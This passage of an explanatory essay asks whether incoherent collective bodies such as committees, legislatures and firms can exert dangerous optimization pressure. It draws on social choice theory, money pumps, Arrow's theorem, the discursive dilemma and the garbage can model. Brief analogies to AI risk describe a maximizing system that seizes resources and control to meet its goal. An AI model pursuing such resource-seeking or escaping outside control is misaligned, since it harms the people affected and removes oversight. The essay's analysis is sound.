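# Whether incoherent collective decision bodies can still exert dangerous optimization pressure

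## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

A collective decision body is a group that makes decisions together, such as a committee, legislature, agency, board or government. Such bodies often choose inconsistently. One majority may prefer plan A to plan B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even though no single member's preferences are circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. It now also matters to a dispute about whether institutions can do harm in the way many people fear from advanced artificial intelligence, by pushing the world toward outcomes that conflict with human interests.

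Some writers argue that institutions already exert dangerous optimization pressure. The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He compared them to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that would turn all the metal it could reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. A company may set out to sell beer or life insurance, but without revenue it fails or a bigger company takes it over, so Stross argues that every company ends up pursuing revenue. Two academic papers make more guarded claims of the same kind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) traces the good behavior of states to their dependence on citizens' labor, taxes and military service, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) treats institutions as something to align alongside AI systems.

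Others think that institutions are too inconsistent to optimize anything. Lawyers have developed a similar view, because courts have to decide what a legislature meant. *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent* (Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo) quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who held that legislatures have many members and therefore "do not have 'intents' or 'designs'". *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015) finds this view in schools of legal thought that agree on little else, from legal realism to modern textualism. If Congress has no intentions, it is hard to see how it could have an objective, let alone a misaligned one. But the skepticism Manning describes concerns difficult questions that reach the courts. A legislature with no view on an obscure clause might still lean the same way year after year on a simpler matter, such as spending.

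Stross listed several agendas within the same company: profit, expansion into new areas, the wishes of whoever is in charge, and the company's overt goal. He did not claim that corporations are single-minded, so some of the disagreement is about what "optimizer" means.

### Strong and weak readings of "optimizer"

Optimization has no accepted formal definition. *Defining optimization*, a statement of research problems in agent foundations (the theory of what goal-seeking systems are), acknowledges that people mostly recognize an optimizing system when they see one.

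In the strong sense of the term, an optimizer has one stable objective and searches for any effective way to achieve it. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes the pure form as utility maximization, which means always doing whatever scores highest on one measure of outcomes, given one's beliefs. Such a system has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which may mean nearly everything. Her example is a thermostat. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, but one that came close to maximizing would upgrade the house, buy research and development, influence the surrounding culture and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees.

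On a weak reading, an optimizer is anything that pushes steadily toward some outcome and resumes pushing after a disturbance. Grace calls systems that push toward a goal without being utility maximizers "pseudo-agents". She imagines a machine with a huge number of fixed rules (if in the hallway, move north) that reliably tidies a house. The machine makes tidiness more likely across a range of circumstances, but there is little reason to expect it to discover strange new ways to tidy or to rewrite itself to tidy better. The two readings mark regions on a spectrum. Exact utility maximization requires more computation than any physical system can perform, so people, firms and machines all fall short of it, some by much more than others.

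In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines the weak reading more exactly. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint is one example, because if a vandal knocks down some walls, the builders rebuild them and still finish the house. A tree is another, because it keeps growing after it loses a branch. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a push. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because it only keeps water in place and doesn't bring back any that escapes.

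This last case helps guard against loose claims about institutions. An agency that exists in 2026 because nobody has made the effort to abolish it resembles the bottle cap, while one that loses a fifth of its staff and has them all back five years later looks more like the tree.

Flint's definition also suits institutions in other ways. It doesn't require a central mind or a separate part that optimizes the rest of the system, and a tree has neither. The tendency may also hold along only some dimensions. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a shove, but not if someone carves it into a cube. The target need not be a fixed point, either. Flint discusses a person working to make money, for whom a higher bank balance is always better and no balance is final. An institution could pursue a larger budget in the same way.

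Optimization pressure is a persistent tendency to move the world toward some kind of outcome, and to resume doing so after disturbances. A misaligned optimizer is a system that exerts optimization pressure toward outcomes that conflict with the interests of the people it affects. Even trees and rolling balls satisfy the weak reading, so showing that an institution satisfies it does not show that the institution is dangerous. The danger depends on which outcomes the institution pushes toward, how strongly it pushes, and how hard it is to stop.

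### Coherence

A body is coherent if it chooses as if by one consistent ranking of outcomes. The ranking must be transitive, meaning that a body that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It must also be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the body either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Philosophers tend to see a failure of transitivity as a mistake, whereas a failure of completeness may be only a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, though most decision theorists still want a chooser's preferences to be such that one could fill in the gaps without contradiction. Institutions have many such gaps. For example, a parliament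 may never have compared a new harbor with a new opera house, and it doesn't need to until both compete for the same money.

When outcomes are uncertain, the usual standard of coherence is expected utility. The chooser gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and prefers the option with the highest total. A gamble with an even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so the chooser prefers a certain 6. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that anyone whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity will choose as if by this calculation, whether or not they actually do it. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. Continuity means, roughly, that no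 outcome is so good or so bad that no odds could offset it.

### A committee that pays to go in a circle

A hypothetical example shows how coherent people can form an incoherent group. Three committee members must choose one of three projects, which they value as follows.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

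The committee also has a shared budget, and each member gains 1 for every unit in it. Each member can therefore add the value of any project to the value of any budget, and ranks all the combinations without contradiction.

The members now vote on the projects in pairs, with the budget fixed. Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every vote goes 2 to 1, and the majority preference is circular. With the project fixed, however, all three members want a larger budget. The committee is inconsistent about projects but has local consistency on the budget, meaning that it chooses the same way on that dimension whatever happens on the others.

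An outsider can exploit the circle. Suppose the committee has project A, and the outsider proposes switching to C with a budget cut of 0.5. Members 2 and 3 each gain 1 from the change of project and lose 0.5 from the cut, so they vote yes. The outsider then proposes replacing C with B, and then B with A, each time with another cut of 0.5.

| Proposal, with a cut of 0.5 | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Vote |
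|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to C | −2.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | passes 2 to 1 |
| From C to B | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 | passes 2 to 1 |
| From B to A | +0.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 | passes 2 to 1 |
| Whole circuit | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | |

After three votes the committee is back at A with 1.5 less in its budget, and every member is 1.5 worse off, even though each won two of the three votes. This happens because each switch gives each winner 1 and takes 2 from the loser, while majority rule counts only votes, not how much anyone stands to lose. Any cut smaller than 1 would also have passed, so an outsider could take almost 3 units per circuit and then start again immediately.

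A series of offers like this is called a money pump. A chooser is exploitable if it would accept each offer in such a series and end up worse off by its own standards. It is often unclear whose standards to use for a group, but in this example all three members would rather have stayed where they began.

The money pump began as an argument about individuals. In a 1955 story that Gustafsson retells, a dean exploits a new professor's circular preferences among three contracts, charging $20 for each exchange until the professor has the original contract again and is $60 poorer. The usual reply is that a sensible person would foresee the loss. Gustafsson agrees that the standard pump fails against a chooser who knows the whole series in advance and uses foresight, and the same holds for the committee. Suppose the members know that the three offers will come in this order and that one refusal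 ends the series. They can reason backward from the last offer. Once at B, they would vote to switch to A. A vote for B at the second step therefore leads to A with 1.5 gone from the budget, and members 2 and 3 prefer to stay at C with 0.5 gone. So the committee accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends with a project that a majority prefers to A, even at that price. But foresight is only a partial defense, because Gustafsson constructs other pumps that work on choosers who have it.

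Some betting schemes only appear to guarantee a group a loss. In *Bets on hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) examined a puzzle in which rational people with common goals but different information appeared to accept such bets. The scheme rested on a faulty assumption about how people's degrees of belief translate into bets.

Incoherence also comes in degrees. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022), a paper on voting rules, calls an electorate incoherent about options x and y when a majority prefers x to y but a chain of other majorities leads back from y to x. It measures the incoherence by the size of those other majorities. In an assembly of 300, a cycle that depends on a margin of two votes is a much weaker objection to the majority's choice than one in which every margin is 100.

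### Arrow's theorem

One might hope to cure the committee by replacing majority rule with something better. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the hope fails for a very wide class of rules. His theorem concerns any rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a rule might reasonably have to meet:

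- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nondictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on their views of some third option.

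With at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs meets every condition except social ordering, which is the one the committee failed. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) proves the stronger result that, under any rule that meets the other four conditions, some combination of individual rankings produces a cycle through all the options. Such a cycle leaves no option in first or last place, whereas a cycle among only three of ten options could still leave a fourth that beats all the others.

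The theorem guarantees that troublesome combinations of rankings exist, but it doesn't measure how often real committees run into them. A group may avoid them if it lets people grade the options instead of only ranking them, or if it knows beforehand that its members' preferences will never take the troublesome forms. A body in which one person's preferences always prevail can also be perfectly coherent, though most people would not want that arrangement.

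The economist James Buchanan raised a more basic objection in 1954, that Arrow had applied a standard of rationality for individuals to groups with no reason to think it fits them. Arrow later answered that transitivity makes a group's choice independent of the path it takes to get there. The three-member committee's choice does depend on the path, so whoever sets the order of votes can pick the project. If the committee votes on A against B and then puts the winner up against C, it ends with C. If it begins with B against C, it ends with A, and if it begins with A against C, it ends with B.

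### Where the views part

The dispute depends heavily on how inconsistent real decision bodies are. The members of the constructed committee have preferences chosen to produce a cycle. Actual legislators and managers may seldom have such preferences, or may have procedures that stop a cycle before it causes any loss. If cycles are rare or shallow, the claim that institutions are too inconsistent to optimize loses its main premise.

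Even if they are common, it still has to be shown that inconsistency cancels out any steady push. That depends on drift, the average movement per decision in one direction, as distinct from the scatter around it. A body might reverse itself on projects every year while its budget kept growing. The committee could serve as an example for either side, because all three members want more money, but a clever outsider got them to vote it away. Whether a ministry or a large firm would keep gaining money or be led to give it up is a question of fact.

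People also disagree about which harms require coherence. A department that grows a little every year at the public's expense seems to need only the weak kind of optimization. A long campaign to escape all outside control, in which methods change as each one fails, seems to require something closer to the strong kind. People who worry about AI face the same question, and some of them rely on coherence arguments, according to which an agent that avoids sure losses must act as if it maximized expected utility.

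## The case that a body with cyclic preferences has no objective to pursue

The skeptical view of institutions began as the claim that legislatures and electorates cannot want anything as a body. Applied to optimization, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An optimizer needs an objective.
2. An objective requires a consistent ranking of outcomes.
3. Many collective decision bodies have no consistent ranking, because they have majority cycles.
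4. Therefore, what those bodies do reflects their procedures and the timing of their votes, and not a goal.

If this is right, such a body can still do harm, as a panicking crowd can crush someone at an exit. But it isn't working toward the harm and won't look for another way to cause it when someone blocks the first, so it could not be a misaligned optimizer.

The first two premises are plausible, but only on the strong reading of "optimizer", since a tree satisfies the weak reading without ranking anything. The three-member committee's objective can't be to build project A, for example, because two members would rather have C. Nor can it be to build B or C, because for each of those, too, two members would rather have another project.

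Premise 3 and the conclusion are based mainly on work by the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and William Riker on legislative intent and the popular will.

### Shepsle on legislative intent

Shepsle's 1992 article *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* argues that individual members of Congress can have intentions but Congress can't. It calls legislative intent an oxymoron and "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". Lupia and McCubbins (2005) quote the latter phrase in *Lost in Translation* to dispute it.

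Shepsle concluded from Arrow's theorem that majority rule cannot guarantee coherent choices. He expected that there would often be no collectively best alternative. The legislature still passes something then, but the result "may be arbitrary". In 1989 the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw had already drawn the harsher conclusion that collective decisions are probably meaningless, because nobody can be certain that they are not artifacts of the process. A historian who knew only that the committee chose project C might infer that it wanted C, although a different order of votes would have produced A.

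Lupia and McCubbins object that Arrow's theorem can't support Shepsle's "often" because it gives no frequencies. It can't support the "many" in premise 3 either, for the same reason. The combination of preferences that causes the trouble may be one that no legislature will ever have. Their example is a legislature in which every member most prefers the policy that subjects that member to the worst torture imaginable.

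Other theorems support the skeptic's case more strongly. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, explains that whether some option can survive every majority vote depends on the number of ways in which the options differ. Suppose legislators are choosing a tax rate, and each has an ideal rate and prefers compromises to extremes. Then no majority would prefer another rate to the median legislator's ideal. If they are dividing a budget among three purposes, with the same taste for compromise, an unbeatable option almost never exists, and where one does, a tiny change in the members' preferences can remove it. This is because more dimensions create more chances to trade. One member can give way on defense and another on schools to reach a plan that both prefer to the current one.

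In a simpler case, three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible. Whatever the division, at least one of them has a share that the other two can vote to take and split.

In 1976, Richard McKelvey modeled policies as points on a plane and assumed that each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. He proved that, unless the ideal points balance in a special way, someone who sets the agenda can lead the group through a series of majority votes from any policy to any other, even to one that every voter likes less than the starting policy.

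Ingham calls these theorems "speculative grounds" for expecting that some real groups have no unbeatable option, since the theorems depend on assumptions about what people prefer. Those assumptions also limit the skeptic's case. A legislature might have no consistent ranking of ways to spend money and still have a stable majority view about how much to spend in total, because total spending varies along only one dimension.

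### Riker on the popular will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker made a broader argument against populism, by which he meant the ideal that public policy should be what the people want "as a corporate entity" (quoted in Econlib's *What Is Populism?*). He thought that if voting reveals no popular will, a government has nothing to obey, and populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

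Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, sets out Riker's reasoning in five steps, although he rejects it:

- Any voting rule that compares options in pairs by majority can produce cycles.
- The outcome may then depend on the order of the votes, and so on whoever controls the agenda.
- People can vote strategically, against their real preferences, which hides what those preferences are.
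- Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences.
- It is therefore impossible to work back from the outcome to what the voters wanted. Even if a result did reflect their wishes, nobody could know that it did.

Riker's last step, as quoted by a critic on Econlib, is that manipulation makes outcomes meaningless, and that unmanipulated outcomes are also meaningless because "they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

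The same difficulty faces anyone who tries to infer an institution's objective from its decisions. Mackie replies that manipulation might go undetected in any one vote, but it doesn't follow that it could go undetected in all votes taken together. An observer learns little about a parliament's objective from one budget vote, but thirty years of budget votes are much harder to explain away as results of how the agenda was set, especially if different people controlled it.

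Riker still valued elections because they let voters remove officials, which he thought protected liberty. But he denied that there was anything correct about the voters' choice. An electorate could therefore restrain a government without having a will of its own.

Many of Riker's critics, including Mackie, replied that cycles are rare. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that cycles are a problem for the idea of a popular will even if they never occur. He imagines a fair election with honest candidates and well-informed, decent voters. Candidate B wins under the Borda count, which awards points according to each voter's ranking. But one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. A populist who holds that an outcome is legitimate only if no majority prefers an alternative must conclude that no outcome of this election could have been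 legitimate, even though nobody did anything wrong. Ingham takes this as a reason to reject the populist's principle. The example can test that principle without being likely, just as philosophers use unlikely cases about runaway trolleys to test theories of ethics.

This defense of Riker doesn't rescue premise 3. A principle of legitimacy should give sensible results in imaginary cases, but whether a particular ministry has an objective depends on its decision-makers' actual preferences. Ingham himself insists that each application of Arrow's theorem needs its own justification for considering every possible combination of preferences. A skeptic about institutions therefore needs evidence of real cycles or some other inconsistency.

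### The discursive dilemma

Judge Easterbrook, who denied that legislatures have intents, was equally doubtful about courts, although courts seem better placed to be consistent because they give reasons for what they decide. In *Ways of Criticizing the Court*, he used Arrow's theorem to argue that critics cannot demand consistent decisions from the Supreme Court without requiring it to sacrifice its essential nature as an institution. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager then identified a problem that arises from the reasons courts give.

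Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly, yet a majority finds a valid contract, a majority finds a breach, and a majority finds the defendant not liable. The defendant wins if the court counts votes on liability, but loses if it counts votes on validity and breach separately and then applies the law.

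List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that reasons together. They also describe three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a safety device. The workers agree to make this sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims and therefore votes against the sacrifice, but every claim has a 2 to 1 majority. If the group decided by voting on each claim, it would make a sacrifice that all its members oppose.

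This inconsistency is logical, which is different from lacking a single ranking of outcomes, but it raises a similar doubt about whether the group has an objective. If the workers as a group accept every reason for the safety device but reject the device, an observer has no good way to say what they are trying to do.

List and Pettit proved that other ways of combining votes can't remove the problem in general. They consider a group of at least two people who must judge some connected propositions. These include at least P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". Each person's judgments are complete, so the person accepts either each proposition or its denial. They are consistent, so the person never accepts both. They are also deductively closed, which means that the person accepts whatever follows from the propositions already accepted. List and Pettit showed that no procedure always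 gives the group judgments with these same properties while also meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

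The three judges are enough to show why. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "there was a breach". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity allow only the number of supporters to matter, so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together imply "P and Q". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it has not accepted the denial. But "P and Q" implies P, which the court has not accepted.

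The proof extends to larger courts. Adding judges in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, keeps support for the three propositions equal. If an even number of judges splits equally over "P and Q", the court must accept either both that proposition and its denial or neither.

### Groups that make themselves consistent

List and Pettit did not conclude that groups are bound to be irrational, since a group can have consistent judgments if it gives up one of their conditions or leaves some questions open. Systematicity is perhaps the easiest condition to give up, and they acknowledge that it is demanding. For example, a court can vote on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, then let those answers settle liability, regardless of what a majority thinks about liability. A group can also give someone authority over the result, as many companies do with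 their directors, though shareholders can revolt.

Sometimes the members' views make special measures unnecessary. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition, so it is as consistent as that member is.

A group can also avoid contradiction by requiring more than a simple majority. With three questions, it is enough to accept only propositions that more than two-thirds of the members support. In a court of nine, that means seven judges. Fewer than a third of the judges reject any one accepted proposition, so even if different judges reject each of the three, at least one judge accepts them all. That judge's views are consistent, so the propositions the court accepts must be consistent too. For k questions,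 the threshold is more than (k − 1)/k. But under this rule many questions get no answer. In the three-judge case, none of the majorities exceeds two-thirds, so the court decides nothing.

Most groups decide their questions over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises tax cuts in January and higher defense spending in June, each time by majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If it has ruled out borrowing, the earlier promises commit it to the cuts. If a majority opposes them, the party can either make the cuts anyway or reopen one of the earlier promises. A party that checks new decisions against old ones has a reason to do things its members would not have chosen if they had considered each question separately.

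In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit developed this idea into a theory in which some groups are agents in their own right. The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that members may authorize the group to represent them or may knowingly act for its ends. The formal conditions apply to preferences as well as judgments. On this theory, a group's attitudes depend partly on its procedure, so two groups whose members hold the same views can reach different conclusions.

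This reply is an objection to premise 3. Majorities may be inconsistent, but the body need not adopt whatever its majorities favor. The skeptic can answer that procedure still determines the result. The three judges find the defendant liable under one method and not under another, and List and Pettit admit that people may disagree about which propositions should count as the premises. But the skeptical argument's conclusion treats procedure and goals as alternatives, and a goal that comes from a procedure is still a goal. If the workers' company decides by voting on reasons, it may buy the safety device, train people to use it and replace it when it breaks, although every worker voted against the sacrifice.

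Some collective bodies may not be agents of this kind. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* argues that legislatures are not complex enough to have intentions of their own, even on an idealized version of the theory. If that is right, the theory may still fit companies and agencies with permanent officials, who can keep track of past commitments and hold colleagues to them.

### Adopting one option and keeping it

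Another reply accepts that a body's preferences are circular but denies that the body therefore lacks an objective. A majority cycle describes how votes would go if someone held them. Ingham distinguishes this static cycle, which exists in people's preferences, from a dynamic cycle, in which the group actually chooses A, then replaces it with another option, and so on until it returns to A. A static cycle does not logically imply a dynamic one.

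His example is a country divided over a war. Doves most want to end it and least want to escalate. Centrists most want to keep the present level of fighting and least want to end the war. A third group most wants to escalate and least wants to keep the present level. If any two of these groups make up a majority, then for every policy there is another that a majority prefers. Suppose the government escalates anyway. A majority would rather have kept the present level, but the government can still raise an army, replace its losses and change tactics when an attack fails. This is an objection to premise 2, because the war effort needs a settled aim but not a consistent ranking of all the alternatives to it.

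Riker would have questioned whether the aim would stay settled. In 1980 he called disequilibrium, the constant possibility that someone will upset the status quo, "the characteristic feature of politics". Around the same time Shepsle, partly in work with Barry Weingast, argued that committee jurisdictions and limits on amendments reduce the number of alternatives that can come to a vote, so a policy can survive even though some majority would prefer another. Riker replied that groups choose their rules too, so the losers will try to change the rules and the instability will return there.

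Lupia and McCubbins look for a source of stability that was not itself chosen by vote. They point out that in McKelvey's model, a group can hold unlimited votes without using time or effort, and every voter is certain of the consequences. Real people have limited time, energy and attention, and are often unsure whether a change would help. A group needs both the ability and the desire to overturn a decision, and these constraints reduce both.

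If arranging another vote takes more time and effort than a winner's gain of 1 is worth to any member of the three-member committee, nobody will bother, and the committee will keep the project it has, whether that is A, B or C. This effort can explain why the committee keeps its project, but explaining why it chose that project still requires looking at the order of the votes, as the skeptic says.

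A body can also keep a policy without pursuing anything. A tariff that survives because repealing it would take too much effort is like Flint's bottle cap. The war is different, because officials work to overcome obstacles to it. The reply therefore defeats premise 2 only when the body adopts a project that people will carry out despite obstacles, and only for as long as the body keeps it. A parliament that escalated the war one year, ended it the next and resumed it the year after would have had three objectives in a row, and might not have kept any of them long enough to achieve it.

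## The garbage can model and the behavioral theory of the firm

Organization theorists describe companies and universities that change course, often without a vote, much like the parliament that kept reversing itself on the war. Their work supports a version of the skeptical argument that doesn't rely on majority cycles. In this version, many organizations have no settled preferences for a voting rule to combine, and their decisions depend on who is paying attention at the time.

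### A firm with several goals

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. Sales staff want a full warehouse to fill any order quickly, finance staff want to tie up less money in stock, and plant managers want long, steady production runs. Cyert and March rejected the view, often taken by economists, of the firm as one person maximizing profit. Augier (2009) explains in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* that decision makers may have to pursue several goals that have no common measure.

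Cyert and March thought that firms mostly live with such conflicts instead of settling them, and called this quasi-resolution of conflict. Firms do this partly through local rationality, in which each department deals sensibly with its own share of the firm's problems and largely ignores the rest. Nobody checks whether all the decisions fit one ranking of outcomes. The decisions can conflict a little without much harm because a firm usually has slack, meaning more resources than it needs to meet everyone's demands.

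Firms also pay attention to different goals at different times. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, repeat Cyert and March's example of a firm under pressure both to smooth production and to satisfy customers. The firm can do one first and the other later, so it never has to decide how much efficiency to give up for a satisfied customer. Cyert and March compared this to a government that moves left for a while and then right.

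A firm like this can be as exploitable as the three-member committee. Suppose every spring the plant manager pays a trucking company $1,000 to switch from daily to weekly collections, so that the plant can make each product in longer runs. By summer customers are complaining about late deliveries, and the sales manager pays another $1,000 to switch back. The firm spends $2,000 a year and ends up with the schedule it started with. Each manager has a good reason to switch, but nobody ranks the two schedules for the whole firm.

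Mazzelli and colleagues (2019), however, argue in *Causality rules* that firms divide attention among related goals by distinct rules rather than at random, and that different rules apply depending on how well the firm is performing. A firm could therefore look inconsistent over a year yet be fairly predictable to someone who knew its results.

### Targets instead of maximization

Cyert and March also replaced maximizing with an aspiration level, a target that counts as good enough. While a firm meets its target for sales or profit, its managers have little reason to look for anything better. When it falls short, they start to search. They look first near the symptom and close to what they already do, and they stop when they find something acceptable. A firm run this way behaves very differently from Grace's maximizing thermostat.

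The target itself moves. In Cyert and March's formula, the new target is a weighted average of the old target, the firm's own latest result and the latest result of comparable firms:

new target = a × old target + b × own result + c × comparable firms' result, where a + b + c = 1.

Suppose a firm sets its next sales target by giving its last target a weight of 0.5, its own sales 0.3 and its rivals' sales 0.2. If it aimed for 100 and reached 110 while its rivals reached 120, its next target is 50 + 33 + 24 = 107. If it and its rivals all reached only 90, the next target is 50 + 27 + 18 = 95. If everyone's sales then stay at 90, the target falls to 92.5 the year after and keeps approaching 90.

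The second case supports the skeptic, because optimization pressure has to resume after a disturbance. Cyert and March's firm first searches for a remedy, but if remedies keep failing, it lowers its target until the damage no longer counts as a problem. Flint's builders would be doing the same if they gave up on replacing the walls the vandal removed and redrew the blueprint without them.

But the same formula can keep a firm pursuing growth even if no one in it wants unlimited growth. If its rivals grow by 5 percent every year, their results keep raising its target, and a firm that fails to keep up will sooner or later start searching again. Greve (2003) developed this part of the theory into an account of how managers set goals and evaluate performance, and how firms change in response.

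Cyert and March added that firms avoid uncertainty. They would rather react to this month's complaint than forecast next year's demand, and they try to make their surroundings more predictable, for example through long contracts and customary prices. An organization with no consistent ranking of its own products might still try, year after year, to control its suppliers. Cyert and March's last main idea, organizational learning, is that firms use experience to change their targets, what they pay attention to and how they search.

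### Organized anarchy

In Cyert and March's firm, each department at least knows what it wants. March later worked on a less orderly kind of organization. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, call it an organized anarchy and give it three properties:

- Problematic preferences: the organization acts on inconsistent and vague preferences, and often discovers what it prefers by acting.
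- Unclear technology: its members don't understand how its own processes work, and get by through trial and error and habits left over from past accidents.
- Fluid participation: people come and go, and the time they give to any one matter varies.

Cohen and colleagues' main example is the university. A professor may attend three meetings about a new curriculum, miss the fourth because of a grant deadline, and find that a different group has decided the matter. They say that these properties are present in any organization "in part—part of the time", so their theory describes some of what almost every organization does, but not everything that any organization does.

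Cohen and colleagues describe four streams that flow through an organization fairly independently: problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities. Problems may be anything from a budget gap to somebody's stalled career. People often have solutions ready before anyone has a problem that calls for them. Choice opportunities are the occasions on which an organization has to produce a decision, such as hiring someone or signing a contract. Each one is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The outcome depends on which cans are available and how soon someone empties them. In the usual picture of a decision, by contrast, people notice a problem, list the options, compare the consequences and choose.

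A computer can be a solution of this kind. A salesperson or an enthusiastic administrator wants the university to have one, and proposes it first to fix the payroll, then to fix enrollment. This part of the theory is a problem for the skeptic, because an organization with no preferences of its own about a solution may still adopt it repeatedly if the same person brings it to every meeting.

### The simulation

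Cohen and colleagues turned part of this theory into a computer program. Every run had the following quantities:

- 20 periods and 10 participants.
- 10 choices, one of which opened in each of the first ten periods.
- 20 problems, two of which arrived in each of the first ten periods.
- 5.5 units of energy per period from all the participants together. Energy stands for the time and effort they can spend on decisions.
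- A solution coefficient of 0.6, by which the program multiplied that energy. This left 3.3 useful units per period, or 66 in a whole run.
- A requirement of 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units for each problem. Cohen and colleagues call these light, moderate and heavy loads.

Solving all 20 problems therefore took 22, 44 or 66 units, which was never more than the participants had.

To make a choice, the organization has to spend as much useful energy on it as all the problems attached to it require. Energy accumulates from one period to the next. A choice's deficit is the energy it requires minus the energy participants have already spent on it. In each period, every participant goes to the open choice with the smallest deficit, the one nearest to a decision. The program moves problems by the same rule, except that for each problem it counts only what the other problems at a choice require.

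Cohen and colleagues also varied which choices each problem and each participant could go to. In an unsegmented structure, any problem could go to any choice. In a hierarchical one, important problems could go to many choices and unimportant ones to few. In a specialized one, each problem could go to only one choice. They used the same three patterns for participants. With three ways to divide energy among participants and three loads, this gave 81 kinds of organization. They ran each one with two orders of arrival for choices and two for problems, for 324 runs in total.

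### One choice by hand

Suppose the load is moderate, any participant can work on any choice, and any problem can attach to any choice. One choice is open with two problems attached, so it needs 2 × 2.2 = 4.4 units of energy. All ten participants work on it and supply 3.3 units in the first period, leaving a deficit of 1.1. In the second period they supply another 3.3, for a total of 6.6. The organization makes the choice and solves both problems, with 2.2 units wasted. This is a decision by resolution, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about decisions.

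Suppose instead that a new choice with no problems opens at the start of the second period. Its deficit is 0, less than the old choice's 1.1, so all ten participants move to it and make it immediately. Each problem stays with the old choice, because the 3.3 units already applied there more than cover the 2.2 that the other problem requires. The organization has made a choice without attending to any problem, which Cohen and colleagues call a decision by oversight.

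With four problems, the first choice needs 8.8 units and is still 5.5 short after one period. When a new choice opens, the participants move to it as before, but this time the problems move too, because for each problem the other three require 6.6 units and the participants have spent only 3.3. The old choice now has no problems and needs no energy, so the organization makes it even though everyone has left, which is called a decision by flight. The same ten people face the same four problems at the new choice, and after one period they are again 5.5 units short. If one more choice opened every period and no other problems arrived, the organization would make a decision each time without ever solving a problem.

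### How often the simulated organizations solved problems

Across all runs, 40 percent of choices solved at least one problem, and the organizations made the other 60 percent by flight or oversight. The table shows the percentage of choices that solved problems, by load and by how freely problems could move.

| Load | Unsegmented | Hierarchical | Specialized | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38 | 61 | 65 | 55 |
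| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 60 | 30 |
| Heavy | 35 | 23 | 50 | 36 |
| All | 26 | 37 | 58 | 40 |

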